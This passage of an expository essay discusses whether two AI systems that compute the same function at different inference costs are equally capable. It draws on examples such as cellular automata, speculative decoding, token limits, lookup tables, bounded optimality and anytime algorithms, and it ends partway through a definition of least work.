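# Same function, different cost: whether inference cost belongs in the measure of AI capability

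## What it means for two systems to compute the same function at different cost

The capability of an AI system is, roughly, the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. Evaluators usually measure it by giving the system a list of tasks and counting the correct answers. Producing each answer also takes computation, time, energy and money, and two systems that give the same answers can differ a thousandfold in this cost. Whether they are equally capable depends on what "capability" means, which can be understood in two incompatible ways.

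A function assigns an output to every input. Addition, for instance, assigns 12 to the pair 5 and 7. A program is a list of instructions that a machine follows to get from the input to the output, and many programs can compute the same function. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one program adds them one after another, in 99 additions, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050, and both give the right sum for any other upper limit, so they compute the same function. They differ in the number of steps they take, which is a property of the program and not of the function.

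AI systems often choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The function such a system computes maps each input to a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible output. Two systems have *function-level equivalence* if they give the same output, or the same distribution of outputs, for every input, regardless of inference cost.

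*Inference cost* measures the resources a trained system uses to produce an answer ("inference" means running a trained model). It can be expressed in tokens (the words and word pieces a language model reads and writes), arithmetic operations, seconds, joules or dollars. An *inference budget* is the limit an evaluation sets on this cost, per attempt or per task.

### Rule 102

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all change at once at each step by a fixed rule. Under Rule 102 in Stephen Wolfram's catalogue, each cell becomes the exclusive-or of itself and its right-hand neighbour, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to find the leftmost cell's value after 1,024 steps. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper on the work behind answers, compares two programs for tasks of this kind.

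The obvious program simulates the row. After n steps, a cell depends on n + 1 of the starting cells, so after 1,024 steps it depends on 1,025. The simulator therefore starts with 1,025 cells and updates 1,024 of them in the first step, 1,023 in the second, and so on down to one, for a total of 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 cell updates.

The other program uses a cancellation. If three neighbouring cells hold a, b and c, and ⊕ means exclusive-or, then after one step the first two cells hold a ⊕ b and b ⊕ c. After another step the first holds a ⊕ b ⊕ b ⊕ c, which equals a ⊕ c because any bit combined with itself gives 0. Two steps therefore combine each cell with the cell two places away. By the same argument, four steps combine it with the cell four places away, and ten doublings reach 1,024. The answer is the exclusive-or of the first and last cells of the starting row, so the program only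 has to scan along the row and combine the two end bits.

The simulation and the shortcut agree on the short row 1 0 1 1 0. Four steps of simulation give 1 1 0 1, then 0 1 1, then 1 0, then 1, after ten updates, while the end bits 1 and 0 give 1 directly. The shortcut fails when the number of steps is not a power of two. From 1 0 1 1, three steps of simulation end in 1, but the end bits would give 0. A claim that two programs compute the same function must therefore specify the set of inputs, which here is all rows of 1,025 cells, run for 1,024 steps.

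Under a cap of 10,000 operations, the two programs no longer compute the same function. Each cell that the simulator updates or the shortcut scans counts as one operation. The shortcut scans 1,025 cells and returns the exclusive-or of the end bits, using just over a tenth of the allowed operations. The simulator reaches the cap during its tenth step, whatever the starting row, so it computes a function whose output is always "no answer".

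This happens only over a certain range of caps. With a cap of 600,000 operations both programs answer, and with a cap of 1,000 neither does, so their outputs agree in both cases. The range also depends on the machine. Sunehag counts the moves of a reading head along a tape, but a machine that could jump straight to any cell would only need to read two cells. The count also leaves out discovering and proving the shortcut, which Sunehag treats as a separate task with its own cost.

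### Two exact cases from language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text one token at a time. At each step, the model runs once over the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

A *key-value cache* is one way to greatly reduce the computation this loop needs without changing the probabilities. The model uses attention to let each token draw on the tokens before it. It computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the strength of each match into a weight, and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that this sum needs only the newest query, but the keys and values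 of every token so far. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, because a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so a program can store them once and look them up at every later step.

Without a cache of earlier tokens' keys and values, the model has to compute them all again for each new token. For a text of 1,000 tokens written from scratch, full recomputation takes about 167 million query-key comparisons in each of the model's attention units, against 500,500 with the cache. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives the general saving as a reduction from order N³ to order N² for N tokens. The cache takes up memory, and it grows with every token. According to Sunehag, if rebuilding the cache takes a fixed amount of work C, the model that has to rebuild it needs exactly C more budget to reach any given chance of success.

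*Speculative decoding* saves time by a different route. To produce one token, the hardware has to read practically all of the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory, and this reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. Checking several tokens that already stand on the page takes about as long as producing one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and independently Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, turned this into a procedure with two models, a small "draft" model and the large "target" model whose output the user wants:

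1. The draft model writes a few tokens, one after another. Call the probability that it gave to a token q.
2. The target model computes its own probability p for each of these tokens, all in a single run.
3. Going from left to right, the program accepts each token with probability p/q, or with certainty where p is at least as large as q.
4. At the first rejection it throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the distribution that remains when one subtracts q from p, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If it rejects nothing, it draws one further token from the target model's probabilities, which the same run has already supplied.

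An example with a two-word vocabulary shows why the output keeps the target model's distribution. Suppose the target model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes "yes" 80 percent of the time, and the program accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8, so an accepted "yes" comes out 60 percent of the time. The other 20 percent of the time, the program rejects "yes" and draws a replacement from the words that the target model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. Here that is only "no". The draft model also proposes "no" 20 percent of the time, and the program always accepts it, so "no" comes out 40 percent of the time in total, as it would from the target model alone. The general proof is the same calculation with variables in place of numbers. It holds however bad the draft model is, so a bad draft model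 only slows generation.

The replacement rule affects which function the system computes. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a simpler variant, which draws the replacement from the target model's full distribution, is also widely used. In the two-word example, this variant would give "yes" 72 percent of the time instead of 60. It computes a close but different function at a similar inference cost, and a user could easily mistake one function for the other.

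Chen and colleagues tried the exact procedure on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using a draft model with 4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the time per token fell from 14.1 to 5.73 milliseconds. The score was 47.0 percent with drafting and 45.1 percent without, which they treat as equivalent because the two runs use their random numbers differently. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, compared about 9,200 tokens from each method on a laptop and found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared, though a sample of that size could miss a small one. The proof establishes the equivalence, and the test mainly checks that the code follows it.

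Speculative decoding can make generation faster or slower. Chordiya's best set-up ran 1.61 times as fast as ordinary decoding, but three of the five ran slower, either because the draft model took longer per token than a small target model or because the software checked the drafted tokens one by one. Even when the method saves time, it uses more arithmetic operations. By Leviathan and colleagues' formulas, drafting two tokens at a time with a 60 percent acceptance rate makes generation 1.96 times as fast but takes 1.53 times as many operations, not counting the draft model's own.

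"Exact" here refers to the mathematics. Real hardware rounds its sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three open models with and without the key-value cache in 16-bit arithmetic, a common low-precision format. The cached and uncached runs produced different text in every condition, even when the program always picked the most likely token. These token differences disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. Strictly, then, the cached and uncached models compute different functions in 16-bit arithmetic. When people say two working systems compute the same function, they usually mean the same up to rounding, and they should say so.

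### Three situations that look alike

"It does the same thing for less" can mean that two systems compute the same function at different costs, that they get the same benchmark score at different costs, or that one model was run at two budgets. Each claim needs different evidence.

Rule 102, the key-value cache and speculative decoding are examples of computing the same function at different cost. In each case, a proof of equivalence covers every input in the stated set, including inputs nobody has tried.

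An equal benchmark score is much weaker evidence that two systems compute the same function. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, so it covers only a finite sample of what a system does. In Sunehag's example, a program should return the larger of two bits, a and b. The expression "a or b" is correct, while "a" takes less work but is wrong when a is 0 and b is 1. Both get full marks on a test that uses only equal bits, so anyone who chooses by score and cost will prefer the wrong one. Among language models, the usual case is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may match the large one's score at a fraction of the cost, but, as Chordiya notes, distillation does not guarantee that the two models' distributions match. Two models can even score 70 out of 100 each while missing different questions.

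The remaining situation involves only one model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The runs differed only in the maximum number of tokens the model could write per answer.

| Token limit | Correct answers | Answers cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
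| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The model got one problem right with a limit of eight tokens and 1,229 right with a limit of 1,024. Its weights didn't change, so neither did the function from a text to the probabilities of its next token. But the function from a question to a finished answer did change, because the limit cut the text short before an answer appeared, much as the cap of 10,000 operations stopped the simulator.

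Verma attributes the low scores to a measurement fault. He argues that the limit belongs to the test software, and that a score does not show capability when many answers are cut off at the limit. Someone who thinks of capability as relative to a budget could reply that 0.08 percent is a true result for eight tokens. The experiment does not quite support that reply either, because Verma used the same prompt at every limit. Qwen3-8B might score higher than 0.08 percent in eight tokens if it were asked for only a number.

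There are two rival views of when systems are equally capable. On the first, capability is the function a system computes, so two systems with function-level equivalence are equally capable whatever their inference costs. On the second, capability exists only relative to a budget, so two systems are equally capable only if they have *cost-bounded equivalence*, meaning they reach the same performance within the same budget, at every budget in a stated range.

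## The view that capability is the function alone

Few authors say outright that cost has no place in the measure of capability. Legg and Hutter come closest in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent as any system that receives observations and chooses actions, and they measure its intelligence by how well it reaches goals across many kinds of environment. They "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". Other authors leave cost out for a narrower purpose, such as deciding when a compiler may replace one piece of code with another, and their reasons only partly apply to AI systems.

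Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, whose rewards add up to at most 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. If an agent expects a reward of 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, the first adds 0.1 to its score and the second adds about 0.0005.

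This formula does not depend on how the agent arrives at its actions. Agent and environment take turns, and the environment does not change while the agent computes, however long that takes. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment before each action, gets the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter also object to a rival definition by W. D. Smith, which admits only problems in the class P, those that some program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length. They argue that if a breakthrough let machines solve harder problems too, those machines would surely be more intelligent, so the definition should not include a practical restriction.

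They bring running time back when they discuss how to turn the definition into a test. No program can compute K exactly, so they suggest substitutes that count running time as well as length. But this is the running time of the program that describes the environment, and the measure still doesn't penalize the agent's own computation. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the step from the definition to a practical test "not straightforward".

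*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same function, whatever their mechanism. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm and basic operations. A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil may be weakly equivalent at multiplication, but not strongly equivalent. The Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and has to tell which it is, tests only for weak equivalence.

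Richardson and colleagues consider weak equivalence too low a standard for intelligence. One of their examples is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than models designed for those tasks, but the match breaks when a small change of wording alters how people understand the task but not how the model processes it. Someone who cares only about the function can accept all of this. If people change their answers and Centaur does not, the two give different outputs for the same input, so they were not weakly equivalent. Strong equivalence does not depend on inference cost either, since the same program on a chip twice as fast takes half the time and is still strongly equivalent.

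### Equal programs with different costs

Programming-language theory has the most exact version of the view. A *context* is a program with a hole in it, and two pieces of code are *contextually equivalent* if, for every context, the completed program finishes with one exactly when it finishes with the other. Checking only whether programs finish is enough to detect different outputs, because a context can turn any wrong output into an endless loop. For example, a context that asks for the sum of the whole numbers up to 100, and loops forever on anything except 5,050, finishes with either of the two ways of computing the sum, but not with code that returns 5,051. *Interaction Equivalence* (Accattoli, Lancelot and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the de facto standard notion of program equivalence. It guarantees that a compiler can replace slow code with equivalent fast code without changing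 any result.

The number of steps a program takes doesn't matter here because the theorist has chosen not to observe it. In the 1990s David Sands proposed counting steps as well. In his *improvement* relation, code u improves code t if, in every context where the program finishes in k steps with t, it finishes in k steps or fewer with u. This is a demanding requirement because it must hold in every context. The formula for the sum takes three operations (add 1, multiply, halve) whatever the limit, while the loop takes 99 additions for a limit of 100 but none for a limit of 1. If we count only these operations, neither program improves on the other.

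Sands' *cost equivalence* requires two pieces of code to take the same number of steps in every context, and Accattoli and colleagues explain why it makes a poor theory of meaning. Such a theory should treat an expression and its result as equal, as arithmetic does with 3 × 4 and 12. But 12 takes one step less to evaluate, so the two are not cost equivalent. Accattoli and colleagues solve this by counting only the steps in which a piece of code interacts with its context and ignoring those internal to either. Their relation treats an expression and its result as equal but still distinguishes a function from a wrapper that only passes its argument on to that function. *Interaction Improvement* (Lancelot, Manzonetto and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the same approach to Sands' improvement relation. For AI systems this approach has a serious drawback, because the internal steps it ignores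 make up nearly all of a language model's inference cost.

Niu, Sterling and colleagues (2021), in *A cost-aware logical framework*, keep both kinds of equality in a single system, *calf*, a language for writing programs and proving things about them. Programs in calf contain instructions that add steps to a running count of their cost. A proof may use an assumption that makes all recorded costs trivial, and with it Niu and colleagues can prove that insertion sort equals merge sort. Insertion sort puts items one at a time into a growing sorted list, while merge sort sorts two halves separately and merges them. Without the assumption, the equation does not hold. To sort 1,000 items in the worst case, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes 8,977.

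This design rests on the principle that equal things share all their properties. The two sorting programs are equal as ordinary programs but have different costs, so cost cannot be a property of an ordinary program. Niu and colleagues instead treat cost as additional structure on the program, and the special assumption removes that structure.

This is probably the best argument for leaving cost out, but it depends on the rule that a program's output cannot depend on the cost of its input. That rule holds in calf but often fails elsewhere. Test software with a time limit breaks it by returning the answer if the system finishes in time and "no answer" if it doesn't, as in the Rule 102 example with a cap of 10,000 operations. Nobody could write that software in calf, but evaluators use it all the time. With a limit, the two sorting programs can give different results on the same list.

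One could also try to define a function's cost as that of its fastest program. This works for sorting. There are 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × ... × 1) possible orders of 1,000 items, and each comparison has two outcomes, so any comparison-based method needs at least log₂(1,000!) comparisons in the worst case, which rounds up to 8,530. Merge sort needs about 5 percent more.

Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that this does not work for every function. His *speed-up theorem* allows any computable speed-up, however large. Suppose one asks for an exponential one. Then there is a function f, with no outputs except 0 and 1, such that for every program i that computes f there is another program j that also computes it, and

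2^(T_j(x)) ≤ T_i(x) for all but finitely many inputs x,

where T is the number of steps a program takes. Where program i takes 2^1,000 steps, program j takes at most 1,000. The theorem then applies to program j as well, and so on without end, so f has no fastest program, even roughly. Its programs have costs, but no single cost belongs to the function.

The theorem proves that some functions have no definite cost of their own, which supports the view in principle. It matters much less for real systems, because Blum constructed these functions for the proof, and the finitely many exceptions to the speedup may include every input that anyone will ever try.

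### What the function is good for, and how hard it is to establish

Leaving cost out is also practical. A model's weights fix its function from texts to probabilities, and this function stays the same, up to rounding, when chips, software or prices change. An evaluator who reports only the function therefore doesn't have to revise the report when prices fall. Speculative decoding ran faster than ordinary decoding in some of Chordiya's set-ups and slower in others, but a statement about what the model can answer holds in all of them. The key-value cache likewise changes the cost of running the model without changing its answers.

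The function also shows what people may eventually be able to get from a machine. If a slow and expensive system solves a problem, people with more money or a better program may later get the same answer. Anyone who judged the Rule 102 task by how much work the simulator did, without knowing the shortcut, would have overestimated its difficulty by a factor of about 500.

An evaluator applying this view has to specify which function they mean, since the token limit changed Qwen3-8B's finished answers without changing its weights. A defender of the view would ignore such limits and use the answers the model gives on the plateau, where more tokens add almost nothing.

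Showing that two systems compute the same function is much harder than defining what that means. Legg and Hutter give a familiar puzzle from intelligence tests, in which the test-taker has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k, where k is the position in the sequence, gives 10. But the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four terms and then 58. However many terms the puzzle shows, some other rule fits all of them and differs on the next.

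Tests can cover almost none of a language model's possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and each would need many runs because outputs are partly random. Random sampling provides some evidence about the untested inputs. If two systems disagree on 0.3 percent of inputs, the chance that they agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs is 0.997^1,000, or about 5 percent, so 1,000 agreements in a row are fair evidence that the true rate of disagreement is below 0.3 percent. This holds only for inputs drawn in the same way. A model that differs from an ordinary one only after a certain password would agree with it on all 1,000 tests unless the password came up.

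Examining the programs cannot settle the matter in general either, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. Accattoli and colleagues make the related point that contextual equivalence is hard to establish because its definition covers all contexts. People can prove equivalence in particular cases, such as speculative decoding, but each case needs its own argument.

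Legg and Hutter reply with an analogy to randomness. Statisticians test whether a sequence of digits is random by looking for many kinds of pattern, but a sequence that passes every test may still have a pattern nobody looked for. If one *defined* randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. They conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and accept that tests for it have limits. This is a fair defence of the definition, but outside the few cases with a proof, evaluators can still report only that two systems performed alike on some sample, not that they are equally capable as the view defines it.

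### A lookup table that passes the Turing test

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a hypothetical system whose function is known completely. Programmers write down one sensible reply to every sequence of messages that a judge could send during a one-hour Turing test. The machine looks up the judge's messages so far and prints the stored reply. It passes the test, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, 2013). In their remark about efficiency, Legg and Hutter reply to Block that a machine that could succeed in so many situations would have an amazing ability, whatever was inside it.

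Suppose that in a very short conversation, each of the judge's messages is ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are then 1,000^10 = 10^30 possible messages, and the table needs an entry for every sequence of them. Most of these messages are nonsense, so one might keep only plausible English. English carries about one bit of information per character, by a common estimate, so there are about 2^60, or roughly 10^18, plausible messages of 60 characters.

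| Messages from the judge | Entries, any ten words | Entries, plausible English only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^30 | 10^18 |
| 2 | 10^60 | 10^36 |
| 4 | 10^120 | 10^72 |
| 5 | 10^150 | 10^90 |
| 7 | 10^210 | 10^126 |

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10^122 bits on any observable process. If each stored reply takes 100 bits, the larger table reaches this limit at the judge's fourth message, and the smaller one passes it at the seventh. For comparison, the 70 billion weights of the language model Chinchilla take up about 10^12 bits, at 16 bits each.

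McDermott allows the judge longer messages, of up to 500 characters, made of 10,000 common words plus a few invented ones and some punctuation. He estimates 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages for a single turn. Fifty turns then give about (10^367)^50 = 10^18,350 entries. (He prints 10^17,500, which seems to be a slip and makes no difference to the argument.)

The table is enormous, but the machine needs only a few hundred operations per turn to find a reply, because it follows one branch for each message. Excluding the table therefore requires a limit on its size rather than on arithmetic operations.

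Stuart Shieber proposed a limit of this kind in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He requires sensible replies from a system whose storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, which rules out a table. The universe is too small to hold a table for a long conversation, so a judge who talks to a real machine for long enough can be confident that it is not using one. With this limit on size, passing the test can still count as evidence of intelligence.

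Hector Levesque made the same point with arithmetic in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). He imagined a person who cannot add sitting in a room with a book and having to give the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed the sums would need about 10^200 entries, too many for any physical book. A book that fits in the room would have to give a procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying, and a person who followed it would be adding. The puzzle therefore rests on a false assumption, that someone could produce all the right sums from a book without adding.

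Aaronson assumes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one of them judges the other to be conscious. A table of all conversations up to that length is finite, and a computer can follow any finite table. Anyone who thinks that no computer could pass the Turing test must therefore argue that passing it takes an impossible amount of time or memory. Similarly, for any task whose inputs have a maximum length, some table gives all the right outputs, so no such task is beyond machines if time and memory don't count.

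Aaronson also discusses a stronger claim made by critics of John Searle's argument against machine understanding. They say that a *compact* program that passed the test would have to contain representations of concepts and some ability to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain how such a small program does so much. Aaronson finds this claim interesting but doesn't commit to it. The claim would mean that of two programs with exactly the same behaviour, the small one has a mind and the large one doesn't, because of their size.

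McDermott defends Block's table. If cognitive scientists wrote a program that models a person, another program could run this model on every possible conversation in advance and store the replies. The result would be Block's table, which McDermott sees as an optimised version of the model. He thinks people should grant the table whatever mental states they would grant the model, though the table lasts only an hour. For capability, this seems right within the hour, since the table can hold any conversation the model can, with the work done before the test instead of during it.

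Even so, McDermott has to account for cost at one point. A person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if a machine answered both at the same speed. He therefore stores a time with every character the table prints. If the time of an answer is part of the output, a fast and a slow system that print the same words compute different functions. Proponents of the view must therefore decide what counts as output before they can leave cost out.

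### Searching through every possible answer

Unlike the lookup table, which is fast but impossibly large, exhaustive search needs only a tiny program but is impossibly slow. Aaronson takes his example from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Given a mathematical statement, a computer can check every string of n bits to see whether it encodes a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the program would fit on a page. For n = 1,000 there are about 10^301 strings. A machine that checked 10^18 of them per second would need about 10^283 seconds, and the universe is around 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

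If capability is the function alone, this search program can prove every theorem that has a proof of up to 1,000 bits, which no mathematician can do. The same method works for any task where a program can check the answer, such as filling in a Sudoku grid, factoring a large number, or writing code that passes a given set of tests. On all such tasks, a page of code ranks at least as high as any AI system anyone will ever build. It has no such advantage where checking takes human judgement, or where only the examiner has the answers, because there is then no automatic test for when the search should stop.

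The view therefore loses the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Whether finding is much harder is an open question in computer science, known as P versus NP. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.) Nearly all experts assume that some of these problems have no fast method of solution, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, solving these problems is much harder than checking their solutions, and a measure of capability that ignores inference cost misses that difference.

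People ordinarily take computing time into account when they say that something is known. When Aaronson wrote, the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. One can define a larger prime as the first one after that, and write a program that is certain to find it, but nobody would say that this second prime was known. Aaronson suggests that the difference is speed, since a known method writes out the digits of the first prime efficiently, while nobody has a comparably fast method that provably finds the second. He thinks that someone who asks a question such as "Do you know Spanish?" is asking whether a person can answer many questions of some kind, and he suggests adding "in a reasonable amount of time".

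A defender can accept these results. "Capable" would then mean that the system gives the right answer if it runs to the end, and the table and the search would both be capable but useless. Legg and Hutter take this position on the table, and it is consistent. But it gives up one of the practical reasons for the view, that the function indicates what someone might eventually obtain, because nobody will ever obtain a proof from the search through 10^301 strings.

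The defender can instead consider only *feasible* systems and compare those by their functions alone. This excludes both problem cases, but the defender then has to define "feasible". Complexity theorists usually call a program efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This standard has the advantage that it hardly depends on the type of machine, but it describes how the number of steps grows as inputs get longer without limit, whereas the questions in a benchmark have a maximum length. As Aaronson notes, the standard also in principle counts a program that takes n^10,000 steps on an input of length n as efficient and one that takes 1.00000001^n steps as inefficient, although the second would be much faster in practice.

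A physical limit would at least be definite. It would exclude the table for a seven-message conversation, which needs more than 10^122 bits. The search is harder to classify because its running time depends on the length of the proof. At 10^18 checks per second, a machine would take about a second to check all 60-bit strings and about 40,000 years to check all 100-bit strings. A thousand such machines would take 40 years. No law of physics forbids this, so whether the search is "capable" of finding 100-bit proofs depends on how many machines and years the defender allows, which is an inference budget.

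## The view that capability is relative to a budget

At 10^18 checks per second, the program that searches for proofs can find any proof of about 60 bits in a second and any proof of about 84 bits in a year. If capability is relative to a budget, both results correctly describe what the program can do, but "it can prove theorems" is incomplete without a limit on how long it may run.

The narrower form of this view fixes a single inference budget and compares systems by their scores at that budget. The broader form takes a system's capability to be its whole *performance-cost curve*, its score as a function of the budget. The two forms can give different results for the same pair of systems. Under the narrower form, the simulator and the shortcut for Rule 102 are equally capable at any budget that lets both finish, but their curves differ at the lower budgets where only the shortcut finishes.

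Measuring capability at a single budget gives each system one number, which makes systems easy to compare, but somebody has to choose the budget, and that choice can decide which system ranks higher. Plotting performance across budgets avoids the choice, but often neither system is better at every budget.

### The best program for a given machine

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, wanted a definition of rational behaviour that a real machine could satisfy. They divide an agent into a machine M and a program l that runs on it. In an environment E, the two together produce a history of events, and a utility function chosen by the designer gives that history a value V. They then define two kinds of best agent:

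f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all functions f from observations to actions

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

"Argmax" means the candidate with the highest value. The first line defines *perfect rationality* and the second defines *bounded optimality*. A bounded-optimal program is the best of those that the machine can run, so one always exists when the number of programs is finite.

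In tournament chess, the best program for a given computer can differ from one that always finds the right move. A program that followed every line of play to the end of the game would always choose correctly, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10^50 times too long, and it would lose every game on the clock. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them wins the most points on average against a given set of grandmasters. That program is bounded-optimal, although it will sometimes play a worse move than the full search would have found.

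In their framework, a function records what the agent does at every moment, including doing nothing while it is still computing. Two programs that make the same moves at different speeds therefore implement different functions. McDermott's lookup table, which stores a time with every character, relied on the same idea. Someone who counts an answer's timing as part of the output can accept bounded optimality and still say that capability is the function. But this timed function depends on the machine as well as the program, so a faster chip changes it. The function view then loses one of its practical advantages, that a report on the function stays valid when hardware changes.

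Russell and Subramanian give a small example with three decision procedures. Each takes a fixed time and has a quality, defined as the expected reward from following its recommendation.

| Procedure | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two-second | 2 s | 0.2 |
| Five-second | 5 s | 0.5 |
| Seven-second | 7 s | 0.7 |

With unlimited time, the seven-second procedure is best. With a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, which is the five-second procedure if the deadline is six seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, the five-second procedure has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time and an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The seven-second procedure has a 30 percent chance and an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so it is the worse program to run even though it gives the best advice.

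Delay can also carry a steady penalty, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. If the penalty is c per second, the best procedure is the one with the highest quality minus c times its running time. Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters by reading the postcode with a neural network. They assume that a network running for t seconds reads correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). Suppose the available networks take whole numbers of seconds. At a penalty of 0.01 per second, the five-second network is best, scoring 0.989 − 0.05 = 0.939. At 0.1 per second, the two-second network is best, scoring 0.835 − 0.2 = 0.635.

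### Programs that can stop at any time

When the deadline is unknown, it helps to have some answer ready early and a better one later. Programs that work this way are called *anytime algorithms*, a term Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in 1988. Many chess programs, for example, search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move found so far when time runs out.

The *performance profile* of such a program gives the quality of the answer it returns when interrupted at time t. Suppose a program runs the two-second procedure and then the five-second one. Its profile is 0 for the first two seconds, 0.2 from two seconds to seven, and 0.5 after that. A profile is a performance-cost curve with time as the cost, and the narrower form of the view uses only its value at one deadline.

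In Russell and Subramanian's model, a profile never falls, because the machine has a quality rating for each procedure and keeps the best recommendation so far. This is not guaranteed for a language model, which can reach a right answer and then replace it with a wrong one.

They say that one profile *dominates* another if it is at least as high at every moment. They prove that a program whose profile dominates another's is worth at least as much, whatever the distribution of deadlines, so one can choose between such programs without knowing the budget.

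The profile also depends on how the program uses its machine. Russell and Subramanian simulated the letter sorter with 40 networks, whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They compared the best single network with the best sequence, which starts with quick networks and moves on to slower ones if the next letter has not yet arrived. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the sequence did about 7 percent better on the same hardware.

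### What a model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from ordinary talk about abilities. They propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Much of the paper explains what "tried" means for a system that may have no intentions.

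Conditional accounts of this kind have to be about what someone would do in suitable conditions, and their proponents have to say which conditions are suitable. For example, a swimmer whose hands and feet are tied would not swim if she tried, but she has not lost the ability to swim.

A small inference budget could prevent a model from showing an ability it has. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B solved almost none of the school mathematics problems with a limit of eight tokens and most of them with a limit of 1,024. He takes this to mean that the model could solve the problems all along and that the eight-token limit merely prevented it from showing this.

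But a limit can also be part of the ability. Running a mile in four minutes is a different ability from running a mile, and a runner who needs six minutes lacks it even though nothing is restraining her. Likewise, solving school mathematics problems in eight tokens is an ability that Qwen3-8B, with Verma's prompt, does not have.

Which reading fits depends on where the limit comes from. A chess clock is part of tournament chess, so a program that always runs out of time cannot play tournament chess. But when an evaluator has left a limit at its default setting, people can learn little from the results about a model they will use without that limit. In both cases, the conditional "it would succeed if it tried" can be judged true or false only once a budget is specified. With unlimited time, the program that searches through 10^301 strings would again count as capable, since it would certainly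 succeed if it tried.

The word "reliably" also needs a number. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten is unreliable, but it may become reliable if it is allowed thirty attempts.

### Least work and grasp

Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, includes both the budget and the reliability in his definitions. He starts with a system in a particular *state*, which includes its trained weights and anything it has stored, such as a chess program's book of openings. A task has performance levels, such as test scores. The evaluator sets a rule for counting work and a limit λ on the length of any extra instructions or hints.

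The *least work* for a level q is the smallest amount of work the system needs to reach at least q, using some input no longer than λ. If no such input lets the system reach q, the least work is infinite.

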